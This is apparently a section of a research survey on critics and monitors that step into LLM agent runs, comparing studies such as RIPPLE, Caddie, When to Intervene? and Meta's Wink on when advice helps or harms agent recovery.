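A warning that an action may lead to failure gives the agent a reason to change course but doesn't indicate what to do instead. *RIPPLE* (2026) tests how the content of a critique affects a coding agent's recovery. It restarts the agent from the same point in a run, with the same code, remaining budget and random seed, and changes only the critique the agent reads. Compared with no critique, a specific diagnosis with a suggested correction raised the rate of recovery within eight turns by 23.1 points. A critique of similar length and style, but without a specific cause or correction, raised it by only 2.2 points. A fluent critique that pointed the agent in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points and caused more previously passing tests to fail.

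*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents that call tools with invented values. Naming the exact faulty parameter raised the recovery rate by about half, to 37.0%, but most agents that received this help still didn't recover.

Longer feedback is not necessarily more informative. Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation that the agent's own model wrote after each alarm. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved without intervention, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The critic had not identified a specific error, so the model had to guess what was wrong, even when the alarm was false.

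A critic can learn to give useful advice from its effect on the agent. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, introduce a method called Caddie that works as follows:

1. The agent starts a task, and the system pauses it at a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic reads the prefix and writes 16 different pieces of advice.
3. The agent continues from the same point 16 times, once with each piece of advice.
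4. Each piece of advice gets the outcome of its run as a reward, and a variant of GRPO makes the successful advice more likely. The agent itself doesn't change.

This reward counts disruptions as well as recoveries. If 15 of the 16 runs succeed and the other fails after bad advice, that advice gets a strongly negative advantage. However, training has to restore the same state many times, as beam search does.

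These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B as the agent. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require facts from several passages.

| Critic | ALFWorld | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.79 | 21.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 20.24 | 23.25 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 30.22 | 29.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 49.72 | 46.88 |

In the last three rows, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per run. The prompted and trained versions of Qwen3-4B also start from the same model, so the large gap between them is good evidence for the effect of training on outcomes. Kimi K3, a much larger model that researchers only prompted, gave less useful advice than the trained Qwen3-4B.

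The training doesn't remove the risk of harm. One of the MuSiQue critics lowered a 27-billion-parameter agent's success on web research questions from 48.83% to 44.53%. On the same kind of task, the small agent seemed to benefit most from advice to search further, and the larger one from advice to stop searching and answer. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so the advice may not have caused the difference.

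*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) instead trains small critics on high-level advice from Claude Opus 4.6. The critics raised six coding agents' solve rates on SWE-bench Verified by between 5.6% and 16.0%.

### Waiting for the agent to recover

Even an alarm about a real mistake can be unnecessary. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents on desktop and web tasks and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. On desktop tasks that all three agents had trouble with, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%.

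An immediate intervention could therefore interrupt a repair the agent has already started. Duan and colleagues trained a model to predict which errors an agent will fix by itself, but they didn't test any interventions, so it is unclear how much waiting would help an agent.

To decide whether to intervene, a system needs to compare the chance of success with help and without it. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both from the same state. They ran Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld and sometimes replaced an observation with one from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two copies. One continued normally, and the other ran an extra "look" command and read the result. The model always chose its most likely output, which removed most of the randomness that makes separate runs hard to compare.

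Across 106 tasks, when the observation was outdated, the extra look rescued 17 runs and ruined 10. When the observation was correct, the extra look rescued 2 runs and ruined 6. So even a harmless command with an accurate result can make an agent fail.

In a separate test, a look rescued ten runs with outdated observations. Eight of them still succeeded when the agent couldn't see what the look returned, so most of the rescues evidently didn't require new information.

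Xiao and colleagues used these paired runs to train a rule that estimates the chance of success with and without the look, and intervenes only when the benefit seems worth the risk. Over 300 runs on new tasks, the rule raised success from 70.33% to 73.33%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. It never intervened after a correct observation. An ordinary error detector that intervened about as often raised success by 2.00 points, with 6 rescues and no harms. The one-point difference between the two methods could be chance, so it is weak evidence that predicting the benefit works better than detecting the error.

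Delaying a critique can also do harm. In the *RIPPLE* experiment, it reduced recovery by 16.9 points. This is compatible with the harm from early interventions on HotpotQA. The coding agent had already made an error, which the critique identified, while many of the interrupted HotpotQA agents had made no error.

### A test in production

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction system for a coding agent that thousands of developers at Meta use. A separate language model regularly checks the run, without making the agent wait, for three problems: departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops and repeated tool errors. These problems occurred in about 29% of 42,920 recorded runs. If the model finds one, the system adds specific guidance to the agent's context, such as the correct arguments for a tool. The paper compares this system with SWE-PRM, an earlier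 one that looks for wasted effort in coding runs, such as redundant exploration and tool loops.

For 15 days, Wink ran on a randomly chosen half of the traffic. With Wink, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. The random split makes these results credible, but they are modest, and Nanda and colleagues don't report whether the agent completed more tasks correctly. The drop in corrections by engineers is encouraging, but it measures success only indirectly.

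In the paper, agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention, according to a language model that judged whether the problem had stopped in the next 15 steps. This rate doesn't show how much Wink contributed, because there is no figure for similar runs without an intervention. Duan and colleagues found that agents often recover unaided, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some agents had already recovered by the time the guidance arrived.

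### Strong agents and hard tasks

The agent clearly affects the result. Vasudev and colleagues gave three agents the same tasks and the same type of critic, and MiniMax lost far more than the other two. They didn't establish which property of MiniMax was responsible.

The evidence on task difficulty is weaker. Interventions did best on ALFWorld, where failures were most common, which fits the formula. But ALFWorld's household games also differ from research questions in actions, feedback and run length, and none of the studies varied difficulty while keeping these fixed.

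Good advice can also help an agent that is already fairly successful. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue until its success rate stopped improving, at 49.69%. A critic trained for that agent raised the rate to 63.56%. When an agent rarely fails, advice helps overall only if it disrupts few successes. If advice recovers 20% of failures and disrupts 2% of successes, the threshold is $0.02/0.22$, so intervening raises the success rate of any agent that fails more than about 9% of the time.
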